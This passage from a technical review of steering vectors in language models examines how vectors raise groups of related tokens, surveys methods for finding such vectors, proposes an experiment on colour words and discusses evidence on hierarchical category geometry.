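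Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, explain why such a direction exists. Averaging the logit formula over many contexts shows that a token's average log-probability is about $w_y \cdot \bar{h}$ minus a constant, where $\bar{h}$ is the average final vector. Tokens that are common across contexts must therefore have large dot products with $\bar{h}$. In GPT-2, GPT-2-XL, Pythia and GPT-J, a linear fit on the unembedding vectors explained 86–89% of the variation in the log of tokens' average probabilities, but almost none of the variation in random numbers. To test causation, they edited the unembedding vectors of individual tokens along this direction, aiming to multiply or divide a token's average probability by up to 20. The result was typically within about 20% of the target in the smallest GPT-2, but off by a factor of nearly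 two in GPT-2-XL.

A steering vector can accidentally include some of this frequency direction. Liu and colleagues found that the final vector contains a lot of it at the start of a passage and less as coherent context accumulates. When they spliced two Wikipedia articles together, the amount jumped at the join and then fell. A steering vector computed as the difference of means between short, vague prompts and long, specific ones would probably include a frequency component and make common words more likely whatever the topic. Removing that component from $v$ and repeating the measurement would show how much of the effect it explains.

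Tests based on logits at a single position have trouble with answers that begin with the same token. "Dark red" and "dark blue" both start with "dark", so a rise in the logit for "dark" looks like a rise in both answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, had this problem when they steered models from one software tool to another. They made difference-of-means vectors from two example requests for each of 15 tools and added them at the last layer, just before the model wrote the tool's name. This steering affects only the first token of the name. Four of the tools had names starting with "get", such as get_weather and get_news. After writing "get", the model finished the name from the unsteered prompt.

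This limits steering to at most 165 of the 210 ordered pairs of tools. Steering cannot switch between tools within the "get" group, which rules out 12 pairs. Each of the 11 other tools can be steered to at most one of the four "get" tools, which rules out another 33. Steering switched 72–99% of those 165 pairs in the eight main models, and none within the group. When Wu and colleagues gave every tool a unique first token, the "get" tools became as easy to steer to as the rest.

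In a second test, Wu and colleagues used 15 real programming interfaces, three in each of five domains such as finance. The interface names in each domain shared a first token. A direction built only from domain averages produced the same successes and failures as the directions for individual interfaces, and steering from one interface to another in the same domain never worked. Wu and colleagues conclude that the direction represents the domain and not the particular interface. The shared first token is enough to explain this, so the result is weak evidence about how the model represents the interfaces. The same doubt applies to send_email and send_message, which both begin with "send". Wu and colleagues describe them as near-synonyms that steering never separated.

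A steering vector may also contain the unembedding vector of a particular word. Xu (*From Geometry to Behavior*, 2026) built a vector for explaining by analogy from prompts that asked for analogies and prompts that asked for technical explanations. The unembedding direction of "Imagine" accounted for 10.27% of the vector's length in Gemma-2 and 7.68% in Llama-3.1. The vector worked as intended at strength 1.0, but at 2.0 Gemma wrote "imagine" 37–40 times in an answer. Removing the directions of "Imagine" and several related words reduced this to 3–6 times and shortened the vector by only 1–5%. This small loss of length is a poor basis for Xu's view that the vector mostly represents analogy itself, because by Pythagoras's theorem, removing a perpendicular part with 31% of the vector's length shortens it by only 5%.

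Such a stray component can create an apparent shared direction, because a push along one word's vector also raises that word's neighbours, as "red" raised "blue" in the four-word model. Removing one colour's direction from a steering vector also weakens the vector's effect on the other colours. In the four-word model, (1, 0, 0, 0) raises both colours by 2. Removing the part along the vector for "red" leaves a vector that has no effect on "red" and raises "blue" by only 0.8.

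### Steering before the last layer

Most steering happens in earlier layers. Let $a$ be the activation at one earlier layer for one prompt, and $F(a)$ the final vector that the remaining layers compute from it, with the last rescaling included. For a small push,

$$F(a + \alpha v) \approx F(a) + \alpha J v$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the final vector changes per unit of change in each entry of $a$. Taking the dot product with an unembedding vector gives

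$$\Delta_y \approx \alpha\, w_y \cdot (J v) = \alpha\,(J^{\top} w_y) \cdot v$$

where $J^{\top}$ is $J$ with its rows and columns swapped. At that layer and on that prompt, $J^{\top} w_y$ plays the part that $w_y$ plays at the output. Its derivation needs no new data, and a single backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training, is enough to calculate it. The gradient of $\log p(\text{red})$ carries over in the same way: multiply it by $J^{\top}$. (Averaging such effects over many prompts and later outputs gives the Jacobian lens.)

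Two words' directions can be much more or less similar at an earlier layer than at the output. Suppose the later layers of the four-word model multiply the second entry by 4 and leave the others unchanged. The earlier-layer directions for "red" and "blue" are then (2, 4, 0, 0) and (2, −4, 0, 0), with a cosine of −0.6 instead of 0.6. A unit push along the direction for "red" raises "red" by 4.47 and lowers "blue" by 2.68. If the later layers divide the second entry by 4 instead, the cosine rises to 0.97 and the two colours become hard to separate. Similar unembedding vectors therefore tie words together most reliably at the output, because at earlier layers the tie also depends on what the later layers do with the difference between the words.

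Wu and colleagues compared their steering vectors with a direction built from the tool names' unembedding vectors. Near the last layer, this output direction switched at least as many tool calls as the steering vectors did. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the steering vectors switched more. The researchers conclude that part of the tool choice takes place before the output layer. But the output direction is the wrong vector to add in the middle of a network, even if the goal is only to raise a name's score, because it leaves out $J^{\top}$. A comparison with $J^{\top} w_y$ would better show whether the steering vectors do more than raise that score.

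The approximation holds only for small pushes, partly because of the last rescaling. Suppose the activation is (0, 0, 3, 0), the only remaining step rescales it to length 3, and a researcher adds $\alpha$ times (1, 0, 0, 0). The Jacobian predicts that "red" and "blue" will each gain $2\alpha$ and that "seven" and "eight" will stay at 6. At $\alpha = 1$, the colour words gain 1.90, close to the predicted 2. At $\alpha = 3$, they gain 4.24 instead of 6, and the number words fall to 4.24. At $\alpha = 30$, the colour words gain 5.97 instead of 60, and the number words fall to 0.60. A large push thus suppresses words that the linear formula predicts will not change.

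Thresholds cause the opposite error. Many units in a feed-forward network output almost nothing until their input passes a certain level. A unit just below that level adds almost nothing to $J$, but a moderate push can switch it on and change logits that $J$ predicted would stay the same. A push can also shift attention from one earlier word to another. Since $J$ is computed from a single prompt, it may also be wrong for other prompts.

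The linear range extends further in some models than in others. With the "Imagine" component removed, Xu's analogy vector gave the best results in three Gemma-2 models at strength 1.0 and made their answers worse at 1.5 and above. Three Qwen-2.5 models were still improving at 2.0, the largest strength tested. These figures are not directly comparable because the strength multiplies vectors of different lengths, but they show that no single value of $\alpha$ is safe in every model.

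The text can change suddenly even when the linear approximation holds. When Wu and colleagues gradually increased a push from one tool towards another, the activation's similarity to the two tools changed smoothly, but the model's tool call switched in a single step. Perfectly linear logits would produce the same jump, as in the earlier example where the top answer went from "big" to "red" to "blue". Finding where the approximation fails requires comparing the predicted and measured logits at each steering strength.

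## How shared directions are found

Because colour words have similar unembedding vectors, steering a model towards one colour should often raise the logits of the others as well. There is little direct evidence of this. There seems to be no published experiment that steers with one vector and compares the logits of a whole group of colours or numbers with those of words outside the group, and the closest report is about birds.

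The forum post *Dreaming Vectors* describes steering vectors trained with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. The steered model was Gemma 2 9B IT, and the oracle was made from the same model. The author fed a vector of random numbers to the oracle as if it were an activation and asked what group of animals the model was thinking about. Gradient descent then adjusted the vector until the oracle gave "Bird" a probability above 99%. The author scaled this vector to length 300 and added it at layer 21 while Gemma answered a request to name five animals. Gemma listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin without steering, and a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren with it.

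The author tried the bird example three times and saw the same pattern each time. This is a weak test of sharing, because the model wrote the names one after another, and a vector that raised only "sparrow" might have produced the same list. The logits at the first name would show whether the vector had raised the other birds too, and the author lists examining the probability distribution as future work. The question given to the oracle was also about a group of animals, so the training target was a category from the start.

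A vector trained for "Owl" had almost no effect. The author thinks this is probably because the oracle never learned to recognise owls. The oracle was also asked a different question, and the author roughly estimates that most examples showed an effect only about 40% of the time. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how Gemma represents owls, and it doesn't show that Gemma can be steered towards birds in general but not towards one kind of bird.

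The method used to find a vector can also make answers rise together, regardless of how the model groups them. Four methods do this in different ways.

### Averaging over examples

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) built vectors that make a model write one noun in place of a related one. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they had GPT-4o write pairs of clue lists for a guessing game. Both lists in a pair contain clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance". One list adds clues for "bank", such as "teller", and the other adds clues for "treasury", such as "bonds". About 130 of every 500 pairs passed the team's filters. The steering vector is the mean activation on the "bank" lists minus the mean activation on the "treasury" lists. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team added it at layer 11.

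This vector reliably turned "treasury" into "bank", but when the unsteered model would have written "lender", the output drifted to some other neighbouring word. The team therefore made five vectors leading to "bank", one each from "treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund", and averaged them into a "super-vector". They did the same for 14 other target words. GPT-4o rated the continuations from 0 (no shift to the target word) to 2 (a clear shift). The super-vectors scored 0.79 on sentences that called for one of the five source words, 0.59 on sentences that called for a related word that was not used to make the vectors, and 0.23 on unrelated sentences.

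A super-vector leads from many words to one, so it isn't a shared direction for several answers. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take its success on the held-back words as a sign that related meanings share a local subspace, a small set of directions within the activation space. The five vectors for a target typically had cosines of 0.3 to 0.4 with each other, which seems to support this. But all five contain the same step towards "bank". Suppose the target $t$ and the sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ had vectors of length 1, with the same cosine $c$ between any two of them. Then

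$$\cos(t - s_1,\; t - s_2) = \frac{1 - c}{2(1 - c)} = 0.5$$

whatever the value of $c$. The common target alone would thus produce a cosine of 0.5, more than the team observed. (The clue lists for "bank" varied from pair to pair, which may have lowered the figure.) The cosines are therefore poor evidence that the source words have anything special in common. The held-back words are better evidence, although a sentence that calls for "vault" may be one where "bank" was already a likely continuation.

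Subtracting the super-vector would be more relevant to shared directions, because that pushes the model away from "bank" and towards the average of the five source words. But if all five rose, averaging alone could explain it, as with any sum of selective vectors. In the previous section's four-word model, the vector (0.25, 0.5, 0, 0) raises "red" by 1 and leaves "blue" unchanged, and (0.25, −0.5, 0, 0) raises "blue" by 1 and leaves "red" unchanged. Their average, (0.25, 0, 0, 0), raises both colours by 0.5 and neither number, so at sufficient strength it is a shared direction, even though the two selective vectors point in largely opposing directions (their cosine is −0.6).

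The same thing can happen by accident in an ordinary difference of means. If half the prompts in a "colour" set produce activations for red and the other half produce activations for blue, the average will contain both, even if no single activation represents colour in general. Real example sets are often mixed. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that some instruction pairs give directions that systematically disagree with those from other pairs for the same concept. For one concept in Gemma 2 2B, the paper's clustering procedure excluded one such pair at every layer it filtered and another at 90% of them. Two pairs were also outliers for that concept in Gemma 3 27B, but excluding them made steering worse. An outlier may therefore be noise or a useful part of the concept, and the geometry alone wasn't enough to tell which.

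Averaging can remove shared directions as well as create them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) picked one target answer for each family of questions, such as those whose answer is a continent. It computed the steering vector by taking the mean activation on prompts with that answer and subtracting the mean on the family's other prompts. In Llama-8B, adding such a vector raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77 on prompts where another continent was correct. The subtraction mostly cancels what all continents share, so such a vector would tend to be selective for the target even in a model with a strong general representation of continents.

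### Training towards one answer

A researcher who has a target word but no sets of examples can train the vector directly. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes how to do this with one prompt. The researcher picks a target text and repeatedly moves the vector a small step along the gradient of that text's log-probability. The post calls this promotion steering. Suppression steering lowers the probability of a text instead, and mixed steering raises the probability of one text while lowering that of another.

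In one of the post's examples, the team began Gemma-2-2B-it's answer with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician. The model tended to continue with "Just kidding!" or "Wait, that's not right!" and then give the correct facts. Steering vectors trained on a single example removed a family of phrases like "Just kidding!" from all of the model's answers, but the model still switched to the correct facts without announcing it. This evidence comes from finished text, so it doesn't show whether the phrases' logits fell by similar amounts.

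Such side effects are expected, because the gradient of the log-probability of "red" also raises "blue" when numbers are the main competitors. Training takes many steps, and the gradient changes along the way. In the four-word model, the final vector (0, 0, 3, 0) gives "seven" and "eight" a probability of almost 50% each and "red" 0.1%. After ten steps from there, each a tenth of the current gradient for "red", the probability of "red" is 59%. Its logit has risen by 7.3 relative to those of the numbers, and the logit of "blue" has risen by 5.6 relative to them, although the objective was only to raise "red".

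With further training, the probability of "blue" peaks at about 10% and then declines, because the colours now compete mainly with each other. Its logit, however, stays higher than those of the numbers. Someone who looked only at the text would conclude that the vector was specific to "red".

Numbers in real models are probably prone to the same effect. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that 36 of the 40 tokens with unembedding vectors nearest to one digit's were other number tokens. The paper studied when a preference for the digit would reach a student, a model that learns to imitate another model's output probabilities, if the student's training never included the digit. The experimenters replaced the digit's unembedding vector with substitutes of varying similarity to its neighbours. More of the preference came through as the substitute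 got closer to the neighbours, except at the very closest, where the neighbours outcompeted the digit for probability. A steering vector trained for a digit would probably raise the neighbouring numbers in a similar way, but these experiments changed a model's weights and didn't use a steering vector.

Training against an oracle allows a different kind of mixing, because the objective doesn't depend on the output of the model that the vector will steer. In one run, *Dreaming Vectors* trained a vector until the oracle answered that the user was a man. With this vector added, Gemma suggested men's clothes, but in Dutch. *Dreaming Vectors* points out that nothing in the objective ruled out Dutch. An attempt to combine Dutch and birds deliberately, using a multiple-choice question to the oracle, produced a vector that did almost nothing. The accidental combination is therefore not evidence that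 the model links men with Dutch.

The oracle's answer also doesn't determine how a vector affects Gemma's output. A second bird vector was trained with an added penalty for changing Gemma's last-layer activations on neutral prompts. It produced the intended answer from the oracle as strongly as the first one did, but Gemma steered with it listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion.

Training can produce quite different vectors even with the same target. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models had to learn what a codename stood for, such as that "City 12345" was London. Training a steering vector that was added at the codename was enough to teach this. At early layers, the average activation for the real thing minus the average for the codename also worked well as a steering vector, but the trained vectors usually had a very low cosine similarity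 with it. For codenames that stood for functions, such as dividing by four, vectors trained from different random seeds also had low cosine similarity with one another. So if one trained vector raises both "red" and "blue", a vector from another run may raise only "red".

### Searching without a target

MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", needs no target at all. It comes from the forum post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. The researcher chooses a prompt, an early layer and a later one, and starts with a random vector $v$ of fixed length $R$. Let $h_i$ be the unsteered activation at position $i$ in the later layer, and $h_i(v)$ the activation there when $v$ is added at the early layer. Leaving out some exponents that adjust how much each position counts, training solves

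$$\max_{v}\; \sum_i \lVert h_i(v) - h_i \rVert \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert v \rVert = R$$

The method searches for the steering vector of a given size that most changes the later layer's activations. This problem has many local maxima, so different random starts can end at different vectors. The researcher then reads the steered text to find out what each vector does.

The length $R$ has to be chosen carefully, because short vectors barely change the text and long ones produce gibberish. For most of the prompts the author tried, some length in between gave fluent and varied continuations. Random vectors of the same length mostly either reworded the unsteered text or left it unchanged. The author concludes that later layers must use any direction that has an unusually large effect for its length.

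In one experiment, the author trained vectors on a single arithmetic prompt in Qwen-1.8B-Base, a small model without chat training. One vector made the model write out its reasoning before answering, and accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. By changing how the model worked, this vector made the correct answers to many problems more likely. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether it also made several answers to the same problem more likely.

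The objective can create a shared direction out of two unrelated ones. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 at the early layer, where $a$ raises only "red" and $b$ raises only "blue". Suppose that each changes the later layer by a vector of length 1, that these two changes have a cosine of $c$, and that the pushes are small enough for effects to add up. The mixture $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ also has length 1, and it changes the later layer by

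$$\sqrt{1 + c}$$

With $c = 0.2$ this is 1.10, so the mixture does better than either vector alone, and a search among combinations of $a$ and $b$ will converge on the vector that raises both colours equally. With $c = 0$ all mixtures do equally well, and which one the search returns depends on its random start.

MELBO can optionally require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, which its author found useful for getting varied results. In this example, the second vector would then be $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, which raises "red" and lowers "blue". The search would return one vector for both colours and another for the contrast between them, even though the model had a separate direction for each colour.

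The argument is exact for linear versions of the method. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand replace the training by computing the top right singular vectors of the Jacobian between the two layers. These are the directions that the Jacobian stretches most, and computing them takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. *Power Steering*, a post about this method, describes it as a local linear approximation to MELBO. *An exploration of the J-lens* starts from Jacobians averaged over many contexts and studies their singular directions as steering vectors. *Deep causal transcoding* trains a small network to imitate the effect of a push through ten or more layers, which yields many steering directions at once.

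Mixed vectors also turn up in practice. A later search with no target behaviour fine-tuned Qwen1.5-14B 20 times with small add-on modules, rewarding each version for output that differed from the original model's. In five cases (25%), the average change in activations gave a single vector that reproduced the fine-tuned behaviour well. One of these five added a third character to the conversation, according to a judge model. At negative strength, the same vector reliably produced alliterative, poetic text. The researcher suspects that it is a weighted sum of a vector for the extra character and a larger, negative multiple of a vector for alliteration. Nothing about the two behaviours suggests that the model groups them. The objective rewarded any difference from the original model, so training could combine them even if they were unrelated.

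### Training towards several answers at once

K-steering asks for several effects openly. Narmeen, Luke and Amir, whose blog post gives only first names, describe it in *Steering Language Models in Multiple Directions Simultaneously*. They had GPT-4o write 3,500 questions and instructed two small models, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to answer in one of six tones, such as casual, expert or cautious. A classifier, a small network with three layers, then learned to recognise the tone from the models' activations. If $f_k(x)$ is its score for tone $k$ on activation $x$, $T$ the set of wanted tones and $A$ the set of unwanted ones, the loss is

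$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k \in T} f_k(x) + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k \in A} f_k(x)$$

The method replaces $x$ with $x - \alpha \nabla L(x)$, which raises the average score of the wanted tones and lowers that of the unwanted ones.

The team tested the steered activations with a second classifier not used in training. For the pair casual and cautious, the average probability of the two tones was 0.12 without steering and 0.99 with K-steering. Adding the average of the two tones' difference-of-means vectors gave only 0.33. Both methods scored lower with three tones. For casual, cautious and concise, K-steering reached 0.79 and the averaged vectors reached 0.19. For casual, cautious and helpful, K-steering reached 0.35 and the averaged vectors reached 0.18.

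The scores can average 0.99 over two tones only because the classifier scores each tone separately. The probabilities of two candidate next words can't sum to more than 1, so their average can't exceed 0.5. The test also uses activations from layer 22, the layer the method had just altered, and the team acknowledges that a classifier trained on outputs might be more reliable. Steered answers in the post do change tone, but the high scores mainly show that a classifier can rate the same activation as both casual and cautious.

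K-steering's push also varies with the activation, because it follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier. A linear classifier, where $f_k(x) = u_k \cdot x$, would push every activation by the same vector, the average of the wanted tones' vectors $u_k$ minus the average of the unwanted tones' vectors. This is the same arithmetic as the super-vector's, and it would combine "red" and "seven" as readily as "red" and "blue".

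The loss also doesn't guarantee that every target score rises. Raising two scores by 3 each lowers the loss as much as raising one by 6 and leaving the other unchanged. In most of the three-tone combinations tested with averaged vectors, and in a few with K-steering, one tone ended up with very little probability. The team suspects that averaging introduced noise in the first case and that the gradient missed one of the tones in the second. The loss would also allow this outcome, but an objective that rewarded raising the lowest target score would prevent it.

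### A proposed test for colours

A test of whether colours share directions has to separate the model's own grouping of colours from all of these effects. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are only suggestions.

An experiment to find shared directions could use twelve single-token colour words, with comparison groups of numbers, animals and days that are similar in size and about as common. It would use 40 prompts after which words from all four groups are plausible, such as "The secret word is", with half set aside for testing. The other half would be used to train vectors of one fixed length at one middle layer, each towards a single colour, with 50 random starts per colour, or 600 vectors in total. If one start in twenty leads to a particular grouping, 50 starts will miss it about 8% of the time. A second batch would then be trained on the same prompts with MELBO's objective.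 Few of these vectors may affect colours, but any that do will be more informative because the objective doesn't target colours.

The prompts should differ in which colour is most likely before steering. If "red" and "blue" were the most likely colours after every prompt, a vector might raise them most for that reason alone. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a fixed vector, built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B-PT, favoured whichever answer already had the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong.

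Each vector has a profile of twelve numbers, one for each colour. They show how much the vector changes each colour's logit, minus the average change of the comparison words, measured on each test prompt at several strengths. The colour a vector was trained for will nearly always stand out, so comparisons between profiles should leave out the target colours. Otherwise the clusters will just reproduce the list of targets.

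The profiles are a better basis for clustering than the vectors themselves, because vectors with low cosine similarity can have much the same effect. Braun found this for steering vectors made from differently worded prompts. The clustering should use half of the test prompts and then be repeated on the other half to check whether the same groups appear.

Random vectors of the same length provide one baseline. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), steering vectors for different languages formed organised clusters, while random vectors all merged at cosine distances between 0.965 and 1.006, as expected for nearly perpendicular vectors. That comparison clustered the vectors themselves. Logit profiles will show some grouping even for random vectors, because related words have similar unembedding vectors. In the four-word model, the changes that a random vector causes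 in "red" and "blue" have a correlation of 0.6, the cosine between the two words. About 35% of random vectors raise both colours, compared with 25% if the two changes were independent. The trained vectors therefore have to show stronger grouping than the random ones.

The other baseline predicts the effect of each trained vector $v$ from the output layer, using $w_y \cdot v$ for each colour and also $(J^{\top} w_y) \cdot v$, which takes the later layers into account. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that steering succeeded where a vector's projection through the unembedding gave the target token a high weight, which is some reason to expect $w_y \cdot v$ to work in part. A second prediction, which needs no trained vector, ranks the other colours for each target colour by the similarity of their unembedding vectors to the target's, measured from the model's average prediction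 on the training prompts.

Suppose vectors trained for "red" raise "orange" by 2 on the test prompts. If both versions of the first prediction give 1.9, the output geometry and a linear approximation of the later layers explain the rise without a separate colour representation. If the predictions are near 0.5, and the gap recurs across random starts and held-out prompts, the nonlinear part of the later layers must be linking the two words. If "orange" instead rises by only 0.5 when the predictions are 2, the later layers are separating two words that have similar vectors in the output layer.

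## A common category part and an individual part

Colours would tend to rise together if the vector for each colour were a sum of two parts:

$$v_{\text{red}} = c_{\text{colour}} + d_{\text{red}}$$

All colours share the category component $c_{\text{colour}}$, and the individual component $d_{\text{red}}$ separates red from the other colours. In the earlier four-word model, the vector for "red", (2, 1, 0, 0), is the sum of the category component (2, 0, 0, 0) and the individual component (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding the category component to an activation should raise every colour, and adding an individual component should pick out one of them.

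Anyone can split any group of vectors this way. For example, one could average the vectors for "red", "seven" and "otter", then call the average a category component and the remainders individual components. For colour vectors, the split reveals something about the model only if the category component also raises held-out colour words by similar amounts.

### Why the two parts should be perpendicular

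Park and colleagues make this idea precise for the output layer. They require that adding the vector for "animal" makes animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat", or of mammals against birds, because a vector that changed those odds would mix "animal" with something narrower. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector. This condition is stricter than the definition of a shared direction, which only requires each member to gain more than non-members.

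Park and colleagues judge whether vectors are perpendicular by their causal inner product, which they compute by transforming the unembedding vectors:

$$g_y = \Sigma^{-1/2}(w_y - \bar{w})$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average unembedding vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the unembedding vectors vary around that average. This step, called whitening, rescales the space so that these vectors vary equally in all directions.

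Let $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ be the animal vector in the new coordinates. Park and colleagues choose the origin so that words for other things have a dot product of 0 with it, and choose its length so that every animal word has a dot product of $\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot \ell_{\text{animal}}$. Now suppose that the bird vector is the average of the bird words. (Their proof is more general.) Birds are animals, so their average has the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ as each of them does, and

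$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The bird vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular remainder. The mammal vector has the same form, so the difference between the bird and mammal vectors is also perpendicular to $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. The pattern repeats at finer levels, so the robin vector is the bird vector plus a further perpendicular part. This assumes that vectors meeting the requirement exist, which only an experiment can show.

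A similar argument applies to the shape that the members of a category form. Depending on the sentence, a model may need any mix of probabilities over mammals, birds and fish. If the fish vector lay halfway between the other two, like "purple" between "red" and "blue" in the earlier example, no push could raise fish without changing mammals or birds. If the three vectors form a triangle, a push towards the fish corner and perpendicular to the opposite side can do this. Four members need a tetrahedron, and larger categories need its higher-dimensional equivalent, a simplex. The argument suits unordered categories, but an ordered category could have a different shape because a model may never need to favour "small" and "large" over "medium".

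### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they looked for a direction along which its words had nearly equal values, well away from zero.

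They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where a perfect member scores 1 and an unrelated word scores 0, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. This is good evidence for category components, because an arbitrary group of words would not pass the test.

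The team also calculated the effect of adding the difference between two category vectors to the final vector. The table shows how much this changes the difference between two words' logits, as a mean and standard deviation over many pairs of words.

| Direction added | Change between the two categories | Narrower contrast | Change in the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
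| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrower contrasts barely move on average, as the theory predicts, but individual words do not rise equally. The standard deviation is 1.22, so many mammal-reptile pairs shift by more than a point.

These results come close to showing a shared direction at the output layer, but they compare animals only with plants, not with numbers or tools, and the plants' logits may have fallen. The team also ran the calculation on the same words it had used to estimate the vectors. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results to Gemma in the WordNet tests.

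### Would random vectors do the same?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the perpendicular directions and the simplices are trivial. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each and found the same patterns. They also found these patterns for animals after replacing Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones.

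They explain this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a by itself a "lant". If each vector has length 1 and the blegg vector is the average of its three members, its dot product with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The difference between "lant" and "blegg" is therefore perpendicular to "blegg", although both categories are made up. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three vectors, for which the result is −2 instead of 0. The average has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires.)

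Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all of its vectors perpendicular. But random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so made-up hierarchies would also give nearly perpendicular vectors. Simplices are even easier to get, because three random points form a triangle unless they lie on a line.

Golechha and colleagues also tested emotions and found that words for joy scored around zero on the sadness vector, although they had expected opposites to score below zero. This is a weaker objection, because under Park and colleagues' theory every word outside a category should score zero, and joy is outside sadness. The result does imply that subtracting such a sadness vector would not steer a model towards joy.

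The first version of the paper by Park and colleagues, from June 2024, had no shuffled controls. The version for the ICLR 2025 conference added several, which address part of the objection. In one, the team replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine was no longer near zero. This control is weak because unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, which is enough to move the cosine far from zero. If a child vector and an unrelated parent vector are perpendicular and equally long, the difference between them has a cosine of −0.71 with the parent.

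In another control, Park and colleagues kept the true categories but shuffled the unembedding vectors. The differences stayed perpendicular, which they attribute to overlapping word lists, since every bird word also helps determine the animal vector. They then drew a separate random sample of 70% of the words for each category. The cosine fell to around −0.2 with the shuffled vectors, about what one would expect from averages of random vectors, but stayed near zero with the real ones.

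This shows that different samples of words from a real category give nearly the same vector, which supports the category component. It is weaker evidence for perpendicularity. If each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors and the subcategories divide up all the animals, the dot products between $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ and the differences $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$, $\ell_{\text{fish}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$ and so on must average zero, weighted by the number of words. Only the spread of these dot products around zero could then be evidence for or against perpendicularity.

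The similarity between sibling categories is a better answer to the critics, because high dimensionality explains why unrelated vectors are perpendicular but not why related ones are similar. Mammals and birds, for example, share the animal component, so their vectors should have a substantial cosine, and in Gemma they do. After shuffling, sibling vectors become nearly perpendicular.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes a position between the two sides, concluding that the hierarchy is real but does not require exactly perpendicular directions. It predicts, from how often words appear near one another, that the main directions of variation among word vectors will separate broad groups first and finer groups later. It finds this pattern in word2vec, an older method for making word vectors, and in large language models. *The Geometry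 of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, restates the view that perpendicularity encodes hierarchy. For shared directions, the existence of a common component matters more than whether it is exactly perpendicular to the rest.

### Category directions inside the network

The WordNet test covers only single-token words at the output layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies earlier layers and longer names. Its hierarchies cover locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, with chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. The study kept only the items that each of four Llama and Qwen models classified correctly in a multiple-choice test.

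For each domain and level of the hierarchy, they averaged Jacobians over eight examples to estimate a linear map from a child's activation to its parent's activation at a later layer. They then ran the map backwards from the parent to get a direction such as "part of Japan" in the space of the children's activations. To check that the maps also worked on new branches, they trained the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

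The team measured accuracy by checking whether a child's activation had its largest dot product with the correct parent's direction. To test causation, they subtracted the correct parent's direction from the activation, added another parent's, and checked whether the other parent became more probable. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels.

| | Locations | Topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
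|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parent identified | 68% | 52% | 89% | 93% | 72% |
| Prediction switched | 67% | 35% | 65% | 57% | 57% |
| Prediction switched, using average child activations | 42% | 5% | 10% | 7% | 18% |

For instance, the intervention moved the Indian city of Silvassa to Japan and turned the baseball player Hank Aaron into a soccer player, but failed to turn LeBron James into a tennis player. The simplest category component, the average of a parent's children (last row), worked much less well. A good category direction in the middle of a network may therefore need to account for the later layers. It is also easier to read a category from an activation than to change it. On a set of organisms common to all four models, Qwen3 14B reached 80% accuracy when the category was read, but the intervention switched its predictions in only 12% of cases.

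The directions did not carry over well between domains. When Sakata and colleagues trained a map on one domain and applied it to another, accuracy often remained fairly high, but the interventions worked much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. Maps for different domains also relied on less similar sets of directions than maps for the same domain. Each map worked best when restricted to about 150–250 dimensions, out of the 3,072–5,120 in these models.

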